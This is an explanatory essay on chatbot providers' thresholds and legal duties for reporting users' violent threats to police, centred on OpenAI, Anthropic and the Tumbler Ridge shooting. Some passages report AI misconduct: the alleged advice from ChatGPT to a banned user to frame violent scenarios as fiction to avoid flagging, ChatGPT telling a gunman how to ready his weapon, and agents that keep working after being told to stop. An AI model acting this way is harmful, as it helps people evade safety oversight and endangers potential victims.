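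| Safety Retention | In OpenAI's systems, if classifiers flag it | Yes |

OpenAI can require Safety Retention for a particular customer and model when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must first notify the customer in writing. In every arrangement, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, and American law requires it to report apparent cases. OpenAI has made no similar exception for suspected murder plots.

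Anthropic, by contrast, initially required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It soon moved to soften the rule with a program that would let companies without data retention keep the material on their own servers or with approved cloud providers.

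Most people in Martin's position probably use an ordinary chatbot account, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans never had Zero Data Retention. OpenAI also designed Private Safety Processing for other dangers, such as people who disguise threats as routine research and AI agents that keep working after someone tells them to stop. The system may therefore affect few personal plots.

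Where it does apply, though, it removes the reviewer that a low detection threshold depends on. Suppose Martin had spent the week using a writing assistant that a small software company had built on OpenAI's models, with Zero Data Retention and Private Safety Processing. On Saturday OpenAI might learn of a severe alert for violence. Its staff couldn't tell whether the text was part of a thriller or a real threat, and might not know which of the company's customers had typed it. They could restrict the software company's access, which would affect all its users, but would have very little to give the police.

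The software company would have the full alert, so one of its own employees would have to act as the trust-and-safety reviewer. OpenAI makes customers with Zero Data Retention responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any legally required moderation or reporting. A hospital or bank may have people trained for this, but a firm with five employees probably doesn't, and the alert could arrive when nobody is at work.

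## When a provider may or must tell the police

Suppose that by Sunday morning a reviewer at OpenAI has read all of Martin's conversations from the week, including the complaint letter, Tuesday's threat and the question about the staff entrance. She has to decide whether to call the police. OpenAI has its own test for when it wants to report a user, but the law determines when it may do so and, in some places, when it must.

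### What the test asks a reviewer to judge

OpenAI's August 2025 policy applied to an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In April 2026, OpenAI instead used the phrase "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Under either wording, the reviewer has to judge how serious the harm would be, whether someone other than the user would suffer it, whether the danger is real, and how soon it could happen.

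OpenAI doesn't define serious physical harm, but it presumably means death or a grave injury. If Martin planned to slash his supervisor's tires or publish her home address, that would frighten her but wouldn't qualify by itself. Chats often give fair evidence of how severe the intended harm is, because people write what they would like to do. Martin's remark on Tuesday that she'll get what's coming to her is vaguer, since it might mean a disciplinary hearing, but his later questions about shootings make a violent meaning more likely.

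The words "to others" leave out a user who threatens only himself.

A danger is credible if there is good reason to think the user intends the violence and could carry it out. To judge intent, the reviewer can look for a grievance against a real person, details that stay the same from day to day, and steps the user has already taken. A novelist's questions, by contrast, tend to follow the story, and the account often contains a draft. Ability is harder to judge. Martin may have a gun he never mentions, and if he writes that he owns one or uploads a photograph of one, the reviewer can't check that it is his.

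A date is the best evidence that a danger is imminent, and Martin gave one when he wrote about Monday. Without a date, the reviewer can look for signs of final preparation, such as a goodbye letter or a question about who will feed the dog. Timestamps help only a little, because someone who goes from one question a week to twenty in a night may be close to acting or may just be sleeping badly.

A danger can be credible without being imminent. Suppose a man writes in December that his former business partner will leave prison in June. He gives the exact date and the address where the partner will live, and says he has bought a rifle and practices with it every weekend. On a strict reading of the test, the reviewer should wait. That seems wrong, because the police could do far more with six months' warning than with six hours', and the man might stop using the chatbot at any time.

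A danger can also be imminent without being credible. A student writes at 11:50 p.m. that she will murder her roommate at midnight if the dishes are still in the sink, then asks for help with her chemistry homework. The stated time is only ten minutes away, but nothing suggests that she means it.

It would make more sense to call a danger imminent when waiting could mean losing the last good chance to prevent it. Under that definition, the man with the rifle might qualify in December, but the student still wouldn't. OpenAI hasn't said which meaning its reviewers use.

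### How OpenAI loosened its test

OpenAI revised its criteria for referring cases to the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A user no longer has to state the target, the means and the timing of an attack for a case to qualify. By 26 February 2026, OpenAI had said publicly that it would have referred the attacker's messages to the police under the revised criteria, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026).

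A test that requires all three works for a written plan, but someone preparing an attack has no reason to write out the plan for a chatbot, and asks about the part he needs help with. A teenager who describes one shooting after another at a school much like his own may have stated none of the three, and a reviewer could still have good reason to worry about him.

OpenAI also changed its published wording from saying in 2025 that it "may" refer such cases to saying in April 2026 that it notifies the police, which reads more like a promise. It added "credible", which makes the test stricter, but dropped "serious physical", which makes it looser. The whole April statement is about violence, though, so it would be odd to read it as covering fraud or insults.

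The sentence about flexibility has the loosest wording. It covers cases with a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence", and almost any angry person poses a potential risk. OpenAI can't be applying this literally, because it made only a little over 200 referrals in a quarter, from more than a billion users.

*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* quotes Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI executive, as writing that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. Outsiders therefore know of one case that meets the new threshold for referral. But OpenAI made that judgment knowing what the user went on to do, and a reviewer looking at a similar account today wouldn't know what its user will do. The company could explain its threshold better by publishing invented examples of cases it would and wouldn't refer, as it does for the model's replies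 in the Model Spec, though a careful plotter could study them to avoid being referred.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets the company share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" (Constantin, 2026, *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*). On paper this is much broader than OpenAI's test, because the harm needn't be imminent, the person in danger could be the user, and serious harm to property is enough.

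Anthropic's policy covers when it may tell the police, but the company appears not to have published a threshold for when it will, the gap Brinsa criticized. The policy's broad wording isn't evidence that Anthropic reports more people than OpenAI, since companies usually draft privacy policies to cover cases they haven't thought of. The Florida case isn't much evidence of that either, because the woman named a sheriff's office as her target and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. She might also have met a much stricter threshold than Anthropic's.

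### What existing law allows

| Rule | May or must | What the provider has to believe | Does the danger have to be close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: 18 U.S.C. 2702 | May | In good faith, that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury | The disclosure has to be urgent |
| European Union: Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Must, if it is a hosting service | There is a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | No, but a future crime has to be likely |
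| Canada: federal privacy law | May | An emergency threatens someone's life, health or security | Effectively yes |
| Canada: Bill C-34, not yet law | "Should", under future guidelines | There are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm | No |

Section 2702 is part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing the contents. Its emergency exception lets a provider give a government body the communications that relate to the emergency. Congress loosened the exception in 2002. The 2001 version required a reasonable belief in "immediate danger", while the current one requires only a good-faith belief in a danger that makes prompt disclosure necessary. A provider that honestly misjudges Martin would therefore have a good defense.

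The exception limits both what a provider can disclose and to whom. It would let OpenAI send the police Martin's messages about his supervisor, but not his questions about a skin rash. It wouldn't let OpenAI show the messages to the supervisor, because she isn't a government body. OpenAI would need another legal ground for that, such as consent Martin gave when he accepted the terms of service.

It isn't settled whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it with email and rented computing in mind, and a conversation with a model doesn't quite fit either category. If the Act doesn't apply, the provider has more freedom to disclose, subject to its own privacy policy and other laws. The provider could report a real emergency whether or not the Act applies, so the uncertainty matters most for cases that fall short of one.

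European law goes further. Article 18 requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime against someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. That threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. If Article 18 applied, a provider would have to report the man with the rifle in December.

The Act doesn't mention chatbots, and it is unclear whether Article 18 covers them. The article applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide, at the users' request. ChatGPT and Claude keep chat histories so that people can return to them, so users' own messages fit that definition fairly well. But people use a chatbot for its replies, which they didn't provide, and storage is a side feature. A cautious provider would assume that Article 18 covers saved chats. It would have a better argument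 that the article doesn't cover chats it doesn't keep.

Even then, the provider's duty would begin only when it becomes aware of the information. The Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor users, and its preamble states that Article 18 gives providers no legal basis for profiling people to find possible crimes. A provider is clearly aware once a reviewer has read Martin's week of conversations, but it is much less certain that an unread flag in a queue counts as awareness.

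Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, lets a company disclose information without consent to a person who needs it because of an emergency. That person doesn't have to be a police officer, so this exception, unlike the American one, could cover a call to the supervisor. But the company must then inform the user in writing without delay, and telling Martin on Sunday that OpenAI had reported him would be a serious mistake. The company can avoid the notice requirement by using another exception, which lets it report to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to break the law.

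These laws allow providers to report most cases that would meet OpenAI's test. The political debate since February has been about whether to require them to do so.

### Canada's Bill C-34

After meeting OpenAI's representatives in February, Canadian ministers threatened to regulate chatbots if companies couldn't show that they had adequate safeguards. In June the government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission, which would have to issue guidelines on when a provider "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force.

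The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is low because Canadian law requires less evidence to suspect something than to believe it, and the provider would only have to suspect a risk. Martin's remark on Tuesday might be enough. The commission could still ask for more evidence in its guidelines, because it must consider privacy, equality and freedom of expression when it writes them.

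The bill doesn't make these reports compulsory, because following the police guidelines isn't among the duties it lists for chatbot operators. Operators would have to send the commission a safety plan that includes any criteria they use for notifying the police, the number of notifications, the agencies they notified and the circumstances. They would publish a version that leaves out the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation, and they could also leave out trade secrets. The bill requires criteria only "if any" exist, so an operator could say it has none, though it would have trouble defending that after an attack.

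One duty in the bill would apply directly to Martin. If a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where he can talk to a human being. The provider could lawfully do this for Martin without telling the police.

The bill would apply only to public chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, and only if they have a large number of users or the government designates them as a significant risk. It probably wouldn't cover a small company's writing assistant. It also wouldn't require anyone to search conversations for harmful content.

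As of 5 December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so they will decide which amendments pass. The main disputes concern a minimum age for social media accounts and the definition of hate speech. The police guidelines may therefore pass largely unchanged.

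British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill in June, although it fell short of what the province had asked for (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she urged Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to provide accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that fall, but it wasn't clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

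### Proposals in American states

State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). California's AB 1988 deals with threats to other people without involving the police. It concerns "credible crisis expressions", which GovBuddy's *AB 1988* defines as statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm the user or others. Operators of companion chatbots would have to use context, not keywords alone, to identify such statements.

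Martin's messages on Saturday would probably meet that definition. The chatbot would then have to show a warning and pause. In the version that a California State Assembly committee analyzed, a second such statement within 72 hours would stop the chat until a human moderator had reviewed it. From 2028, operators would report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, a public health body. The bill reached the Assembly floor on 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters.

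Colorado has passed a law requiring operators to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm and to report on it to the attorney general every year. According to the summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, the law does not require operators to disclose confidential information.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has come closest to asking for mandatory reporting. In WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), he argues that certain users' questions should at least have been flagged to law enforcement, so that officers could "make their own criminal threat assessment". His proposed law would make a business liable if an AI system it owns, controls or distributes is involved in a crime, according to the State AG Report. The penalties would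 include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state, CBS News reports.

Nobody had drafted that bill as of September, and lawmakers can't consider it before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session. As described, it has no reporting threshold, but it could change what companies report, because a provider liable for crimes involving its chatbot has a strong reason to tell the police early and often.

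On 3 December, a coalition of state and local prosecutors also urged AI companies to expand their safeguards, as reported in Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The request is not legally binding.

### Whether reporting should be compulsory

If Martin wrote the same messages to three chatbots, one provider might report him, another might ban him and the third might never review them. His supervisor's safety would depend on which app he used. A legal duty would give all three providers the same minimum standard. It would also let a regulator or court examine decisions that companies now make in private, using criteria they can change at any time.

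Uthmeier's point about officers making their own assessment supports a low threshold for reporting as well as a duty to report. The police can check gun records and earlier complaints, so a case that looks weak to a reviewer may look serious to them. But they can check only a limited number of people, and each check exposes someone to suspicion over words he thought were private.

The main objection to a duty to report is that companies would report defensively. Suppose the law fines a provider $10 million for failing to report someone who goes on to attack, and each report costs the provider $100 in staff time (invented figures). A provider that cared only about money would report anyone whose chance of attacking exceeded one in 100,000. Near that threshold, it would report almost 100,000 harmless people for every attacker, and they and the police would bear the consequences. Real companies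 also worry about losing users' trust, which would reduce the number of reports, but probably not enough to offset a penalty of that size.

The American requirement to report child abuse images suggests that the number of reports can be a problem. Providers must report apparent abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that officers struggled to tell which reports to investigate first. An abuse image is easier to recognize than a sincere threat, so mandatory reports of violent talk could contain an even larger share of harmless cases.

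The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University objects instead that a reporting duty takes effect only when harm is already close, so a law built around it would rely entirely on a last resort and neglect the design of the chatbot. It also points out that companies would have to disclose private conversations on a scale that is hard to reconcile with Canada's constitutional rights. The point about design is a good argument against a law that only requires reporting, but Bill C-34 already combines its police guidelines with duties about design.

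Even publishing the criteria might lead to over-reporting, according to Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. The article argues that companies will take the bill's disclosure requirement as encouragement to hand over sensitive chats that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to get. That could happen, since a company that had reported few people would look careless after an attack. But the published count would also help reveal whether a company had needlessly reported thousands of people, provided someone tracked the outcomes of the reports. The bill as introduced doesn't require operators to provide that information.

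A narrower duty might keep most of the benefit. The law could require a report only after a trained reviewer has concluded that a case meets a high threshold, and could protect companies from penalties for honest mistakes in reporting or not reporting a case. A company might then discourage its reviewers from reaching that conclusion, so an outside auditor would have to sample the cases they dismissed. The safety plans in Bill C-34 are a partial step toward this, but the bill's threshold is much lower.

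### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies, so OpenAI can scan its users' chats without a warrant and give the police what it finds. But if the government makes the company search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The search may then need a warrant, and no judge would issue one for the conversations of everyone who uses a chatbot.

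A private company's search can count as a government search even if the government didn't order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated private railroads' drug tests as government searches even where federal rules only authorized them, because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted the results. The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable for railroad safety. A state that required AI companies to read private conversations for signs of violence would have a harder time arguing that those searches were reasonable.

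Congress requires providers to report child abuse images they find, but expressly doesn't require them to search for such images. Appeals courts have generally accepted that scanning under this arrangement is a private search rather than a government one. A law on violent threats could copy this approach, but a provider could then avoid having to report threats by not scanning for them. If legislators also required scanning, defendants would have a much stronger claim that the search was unconstitutional. A report could still prevent an attack, but if a court excluded the evidence, prosecutors might be unable to convict the person who planned it.

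Canada has a similar protection in section 8 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The government's analysis of the bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists section 8 among the rights the bill engages. Because the bill requires no general search and words its police guidelines as advice, the government can argue that companies are still acting for themselves.

Human review helps with the constitutional problem too. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled that this was an unlawful search because the officer had seen more than anyone at Google. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result in a similar case the year before. If a reviewer has read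 Martin's messages and OpenAI sends the police only those, the officers see nothing that she hasn't seen. If software forwarded his whole account unread, they might need a warrant to open it, unless the emergency excused them from getting one.

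## What happened when providers stayed silent and when they reported

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user who had been writing about gun violence. It considered telling the police but told nobody outside the company. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since reported hundreds of users and Anthropic at least two, and a few of those cases have become public.

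### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, O'Leary (2026) wrote that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the account to the police. They decided to ban the account but not refer it, because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what it could see.

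About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it. Mother Jones (2026) reports that another reason OpenAI gave for caution was the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family.

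OpenAI's automated detection flagged this user for human review eight months before the attack, so a lower detection threshold would not have changed the June decision.

She also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. Something evidently linked the account to her, but the link may have been useful only once staff knew whom to look for.

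On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the town's secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later, according to a CBC report that Mother Jones cites.

Citing unsealed police filings, CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026) reports that the FBI told investigators on 15 February that OpenAI had located two accounts. On 6 March a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the records within 14 days. The officer who applied for the order wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, OpenAI was not under investigation.

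### What OpenAI promised Canada

O'Leary's letter is dated 26 February, two days after OpenAI met Canadian ministers. Besides writing that OpenAI would now refer the banned account to the police, she committed the company to several changes:

- It would set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police.
- It would get better at detecting banned users who return, starting with those who pose the highest risk.
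- It would keep revising its referral criteria with the government and outside experts, and work on being more open about its reports to the police.
- It would periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence.
- It would direct users in distress to helplines in their own area.

The direct contact fixes a weakness. If a warning about an attack planned for Monday has to go from San Francisco to the FBI and then to the RCMP, each office can delay it by hours that the local police need. Better detection of returning users also addresses a known failure. Reassessing the detection thresholds is sensible, but it concerns the one stage known to have worked in June.

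It isn't clear when OpenAI loosened its referral criteria. The company described the new criteria publicly after the attack, but O'Leary wrote that it had changed its protocol "over the past several months" and had brought in outside experts "several months ago", so at least part of the revision may have come before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI for the date but didn't get one.

The date matters because OpenAI could have applied looser criteria to old cases as well as new ones. If it had them by December, for example, a reviewer could have reopened the June file and reported the user two months before the attack. Solomon later asked OpenAI to recheck messages it had flagged in the previous year, and The Logic reports that Sam Altman told him the reassessment was already under way. Any provider that lowers its reporting threshold ought to recheck its flagged cases without waiting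 for a minister to ask, because its reviewers have already read them once and the people in them may still be dangerous.

In April, Altman apologized to the town in a letter, which the local newspaper Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the letter was authentic. Altman had earlier agreed with the mayor and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, that a public apology was necessary.

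The apology doesn't settle whether OpenAI's staff broke the company's own rules. O'Leary said the account had not met the threshold in force at the time. A company can follow its rules correctly and still be sorry for the result, because the rules themselves may be bad.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman in April. Students, teachers and others who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers the claims and the company's reply.

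| Question | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Did people review the account in June 2025? | Yes, after an automated flag | Yes |
| What did they find? | No credible and imminent planning | A credible threat of gun violence against real people |
| Who rejected a referral? | Not Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
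| Why? | The case did not meet the threshold | To protect the company's public image |

The first row is established fact, as are the ban, the second account and the lack of any report before the attack. The rest is disputed. One complaint makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public-relations considerations played any part.

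The two accounts of what the reviewers found conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's test required a threat to be both credible and imminent. The investigators could have thought the threat credible and recommended a report, as the plaintiffs allege, while the decision-makers saw no sign that an attack was imminent. Kwon didn't deny in the statement to Bond that some staff wanted to call the police.

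What needs fixing depends on who made the decision, which is disputed. If the staff applied a rule that was too strict, looser criteria should help. If executives overruled investigators for business reasons, they could do so again under any criteria. It would then be better to let the investigators make the referral themselves, or at least to require anyone who overrules them to give written reasons.

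The province itself sued OpenAI in California later that month. According to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the attorney general, Niki Sharma, also complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history. An RCMP spokesman said that every company that received a request in the investigation had complied, so the refusal to the province doesn't mean that OpenAI withheld the chats from the police.

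Some of what she wrote may since have become public. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarizes a second Mother Jones article, published in September, which doesn't describe its sources. The article alleges that OpenAI banned her first account over talk of attacking a well-known shopping mall. It also alleges that on her second account, ChatGPT advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged, then answered a question about an attack after she called it hypothetical. OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

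If the claim about the mall is right, the June case was harder to judge than it seems in hindsight. There was a target, but it was the wrong one, since a famous mall can't have been in a remote northern town. A reviewer who knew where she lived might have thought she was a teenager fantasizing about a faraway place. The claim about the second account would be worse for OpenAI, because its own model would have given a banned user instructions for evading its software.

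### What an earlier call could have changed

The police already knew she was troubled. CTV News reports that officers had visited her home repeatedly over several years because of her mental health, and had taken her for assessment under the Mental Health Act. Their last contact with her was in 2025. They had once seized guns from the house, then returned them when the lawful owner petitioned. Mother Jones adds that police had gone to the home in 2023 after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms.

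In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab uses this history to caution against blaming OpenAI too quickly, arguing that AI providers lack the context to know when a threat is real. He is right about the provider, but the police had much of the missing context and had not seen the chats. With a report of extensive writing about gun violence, an officer could have looked up the name and found a record of psychiatric assessments and of guns being seized. That officer would have had far more reason to act than OpenAI's reviewers did.

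Other people may have had more information. The day after the attack, the gaming platform Roblox removed an account of hers because it had hosted a simulation of a massacre in a shopping mall. The simulation had only seven recorded visits. CTV News doesn't report when she made it, so it may not have existed in June. If it did, investigators looking into her online activity might have found it.

The hardest part to judge is whether police could have kept her from getting a gun. Canadian law lets police ask a judge for a warrant to seize weapons from someone who may endanger others, even if they haven't charged that person. B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), issued three days after the attack, reports that the main gun used at the school had never been in RCMP hands and that its origin was unknown. Police had also never seized the shotgun believed to have been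 used at the home, so neither weapon was among the guns they had returned.

If the gun used at the school was already in the house in June 2025, a search prompted by a report from OpenAI might have found it. If she got it the following January, a June search would have found nothing, and she would have learned that the police were interested in her. Officers seized other firearms from the home after the attack, which suggests that a search at the right time would have found something. But the police might have had to return any guns they seized, as they had before.

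The effect of a police visit can also fade. Eight months separated the ban from the attack, and an officer who visited in June and left reassured might have closed the file by August. To protect the school, the police would probably have needed to stay in touch with her, alone or with mental health services, and no public evidence shows whether they would have.

Police sometimes do nothing with the reports they receive. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's tip line that a young man in Parkland, Florida, owned guns and might attack a school. The FBI never passed the information to its Miami office, and about six weeks later he killed 17 people at his old high school. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones of "many cases of reports to law enforcement where they didn't react appropriately."

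Mother Jones concludes that it is "difficult to know" whether a report would have prevented the attack, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. British Columbia's word "could" is fair, because a report would have given the police a chance they didn't get, but nobody has shown that they would have succeeded. To win, the plaintiffs will generally have to persuade a court that OpenAI's silence was a substantial factor in what happened, which requires much more than showing a missed chance.

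Officers had already been to the house repeatedly and had a record, so the case against reporting was also unusually weak here, though OpenAI couldn't have known that. The usual worry is that a report will send officers to a harmless stranger's home, frighten everyone there and leave a lasting record.

### How much time a provider has

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The local television station WCTV obtained the accused man's ChatGPT conversations, which Mother Jones describes. He had written about suicide and asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union would be busiest. About three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to get his gun ready to fire, and ChatGPT told him.

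No review team could have acted on the last question in three minutes. Only refusing to answer it could have made a difference, and perhaps only a small one. The earlier questions left more time to act, and together they closely resemble Martin's week. OpenAI said it identified the account after learning of the attack and then gave the information to the police. It's not publicly known whether the software had flagged any of the earlier messages.

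A teenager in Finland used ChatGPT for nearly four months before he stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025. Mother Jones, citing a CNN report on court documents, writes that he made hundreds of queries, on subjects including stabbing, hiding evidence and mass killings. OpenAI hasn't commented publicly on the case. If that account is accurate, reviewers would have had weeks to notice him.

The time available to act ranged from minutes to months. A fast review queue would help most with someone like the Florida gunman on his last day, if the signs appeared a few hours before the attack. For the Finnish teenager and the Tumbler Ridge attacker, even a week-long review would have left plenty of time. Whether anyone noticed and what they decided mattered more than speed in those two cases.

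### What OpenAI's count of referrals leaves out

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. That is about two a day, or roughly one for every five million users. OpenAI said the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." But as Rijo points out, it didn't name the countries involved, distinguish threats against particular people from broader plots, or say how many arrests and charges followed. It also didn't give the numbers of flags and bans, or any figures for earlier quarters.

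OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearinghouse from January to June 2026. At that rate, OpenAI files more than 300 of these reports for every violence referral. Much of the difference is presumably because the law requires only the child-safety reports.

The page also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in those six months, or about 14 a quarter. If the rate was similar over the summer, OpenAI was telling the authorities about possible violence far more often than they were making emergency requests for data. The police may not know that a suspect uses ChatGPT until OpenAI tells them.

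After Tumbler Ridge, Geist (2026) argued that companies should publish yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and police, and warned against "opening the police-reporting floodgates" by lowering the standard for reporting. Publishing the totals would make that warning easier to follow, because they would show whether reports had risen sharply.

OpenAI's Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and then every six months, might provide some of this. OpenAI has promised anonymized examples of how violent intent shows up in conversations, along with policy changes and supporting data. It hasn't committed to publishing figures on referrals by country, bans or automatically ended chats. Readers still won't be able to compare the new criteria with the old unless the first edition includes figures from before July 2026.

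Data on outcomes would be the most useful addition and the hardest to collect, because police who visit someone and find nothing have little reason to write back to OpenAI. The company could ask each agency a few standard questions after a month or two, such as whether officers found a weapon and whether they already knew the person. Even if only a third of agencies replied, their answers would be more useful than a total alone.

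### The cases OpenAI cites as successes

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news stories. One comes from Espírito Santo, a state in Brazil, where a farmer aged 36 stands accused of using ChatGPT for two months to talk through killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. Rijo reports that OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

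The referral may well have saved a child's life. The alleged victim was identifiable and lived within reach, and the order to stay away protects him in a way that nothing inside ChatGPT could. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty, and the published facts can't establish that he would have gone through with it. Prevention nearly always leaves this doubt, because a plot that the police interrupt and a fantasy that would never have been acted on both end without an attack. Evidence of preparation, such as a loaded gun in a bag or a train ticket for the day of the planned attack, would help to tell them apart.

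He also can't be one of the 200-odd people in OpenAI's third-quarter count, even though OpenAI cited his case as evidence of what those referrals achieve. If he had spent 54 days in custody by 13 August, the police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter began.

His lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies. This concern applies well beyond Brazil. Investigators need the replies to judge whether a message about killing someone answered a request for the next chapter of a crime story or followed encouragement from the model. A provider has a reason to leave out the replies, because they may contain evidence against the provider.

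The second story, from a Florida television station, is about cyberstalking in South Palm Beach. Stalking is a crime already in progress, and ending it is a good reason to report, but a report can do that without disrupting a violent plot.

### The Florida woman who called Claude a diary

Anthropic's two best-documented referrals of 2026 both concern people who had named a target and mentioned a gun.

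| Referral | Time from message to report | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Brazil | Unclear; the chats spanned two months | 54 days in custody, then release with conditions |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Nearly four days | No arrest as of early September |
| Anthropic, Florida | Four days at most | Arrest and a felony charge |

According to the arrest report described in Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026), the Florida woman threatened the Lee County Sheriff's Office on Saturday 26 September and mentioned her new gun on Sunday. After Anthropic reported her, deputies detained her at home without incident. By Wednesday prosecutors had charged her with threatening a mass shooting, and a court later set her arraignment for 2 November. Constantin cites Tom's Hardware, which counted this as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

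This decision was easier than the one in Tumbler Ridge because the reviewers saw references to a specific building and a new weapon on consecutive days. Anthropic's speed is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the company would have reported a teenager who wrote at length about shootings without mentioning a plan to attack any place near her.

She later said she used AI like a diary, according to the sheriff, Carmine Marceno. People write appalling things in diaries and mostly don't act on them. That doesn't make the referral a mistake, because the reviewers couldn't know how she saw the conversation, and a diary entry about a real sheriff's office and a new gun would worry anyone who read it. Her explanation is a better argument against the criminal charge, since the police can check on a person without prosecuting her.

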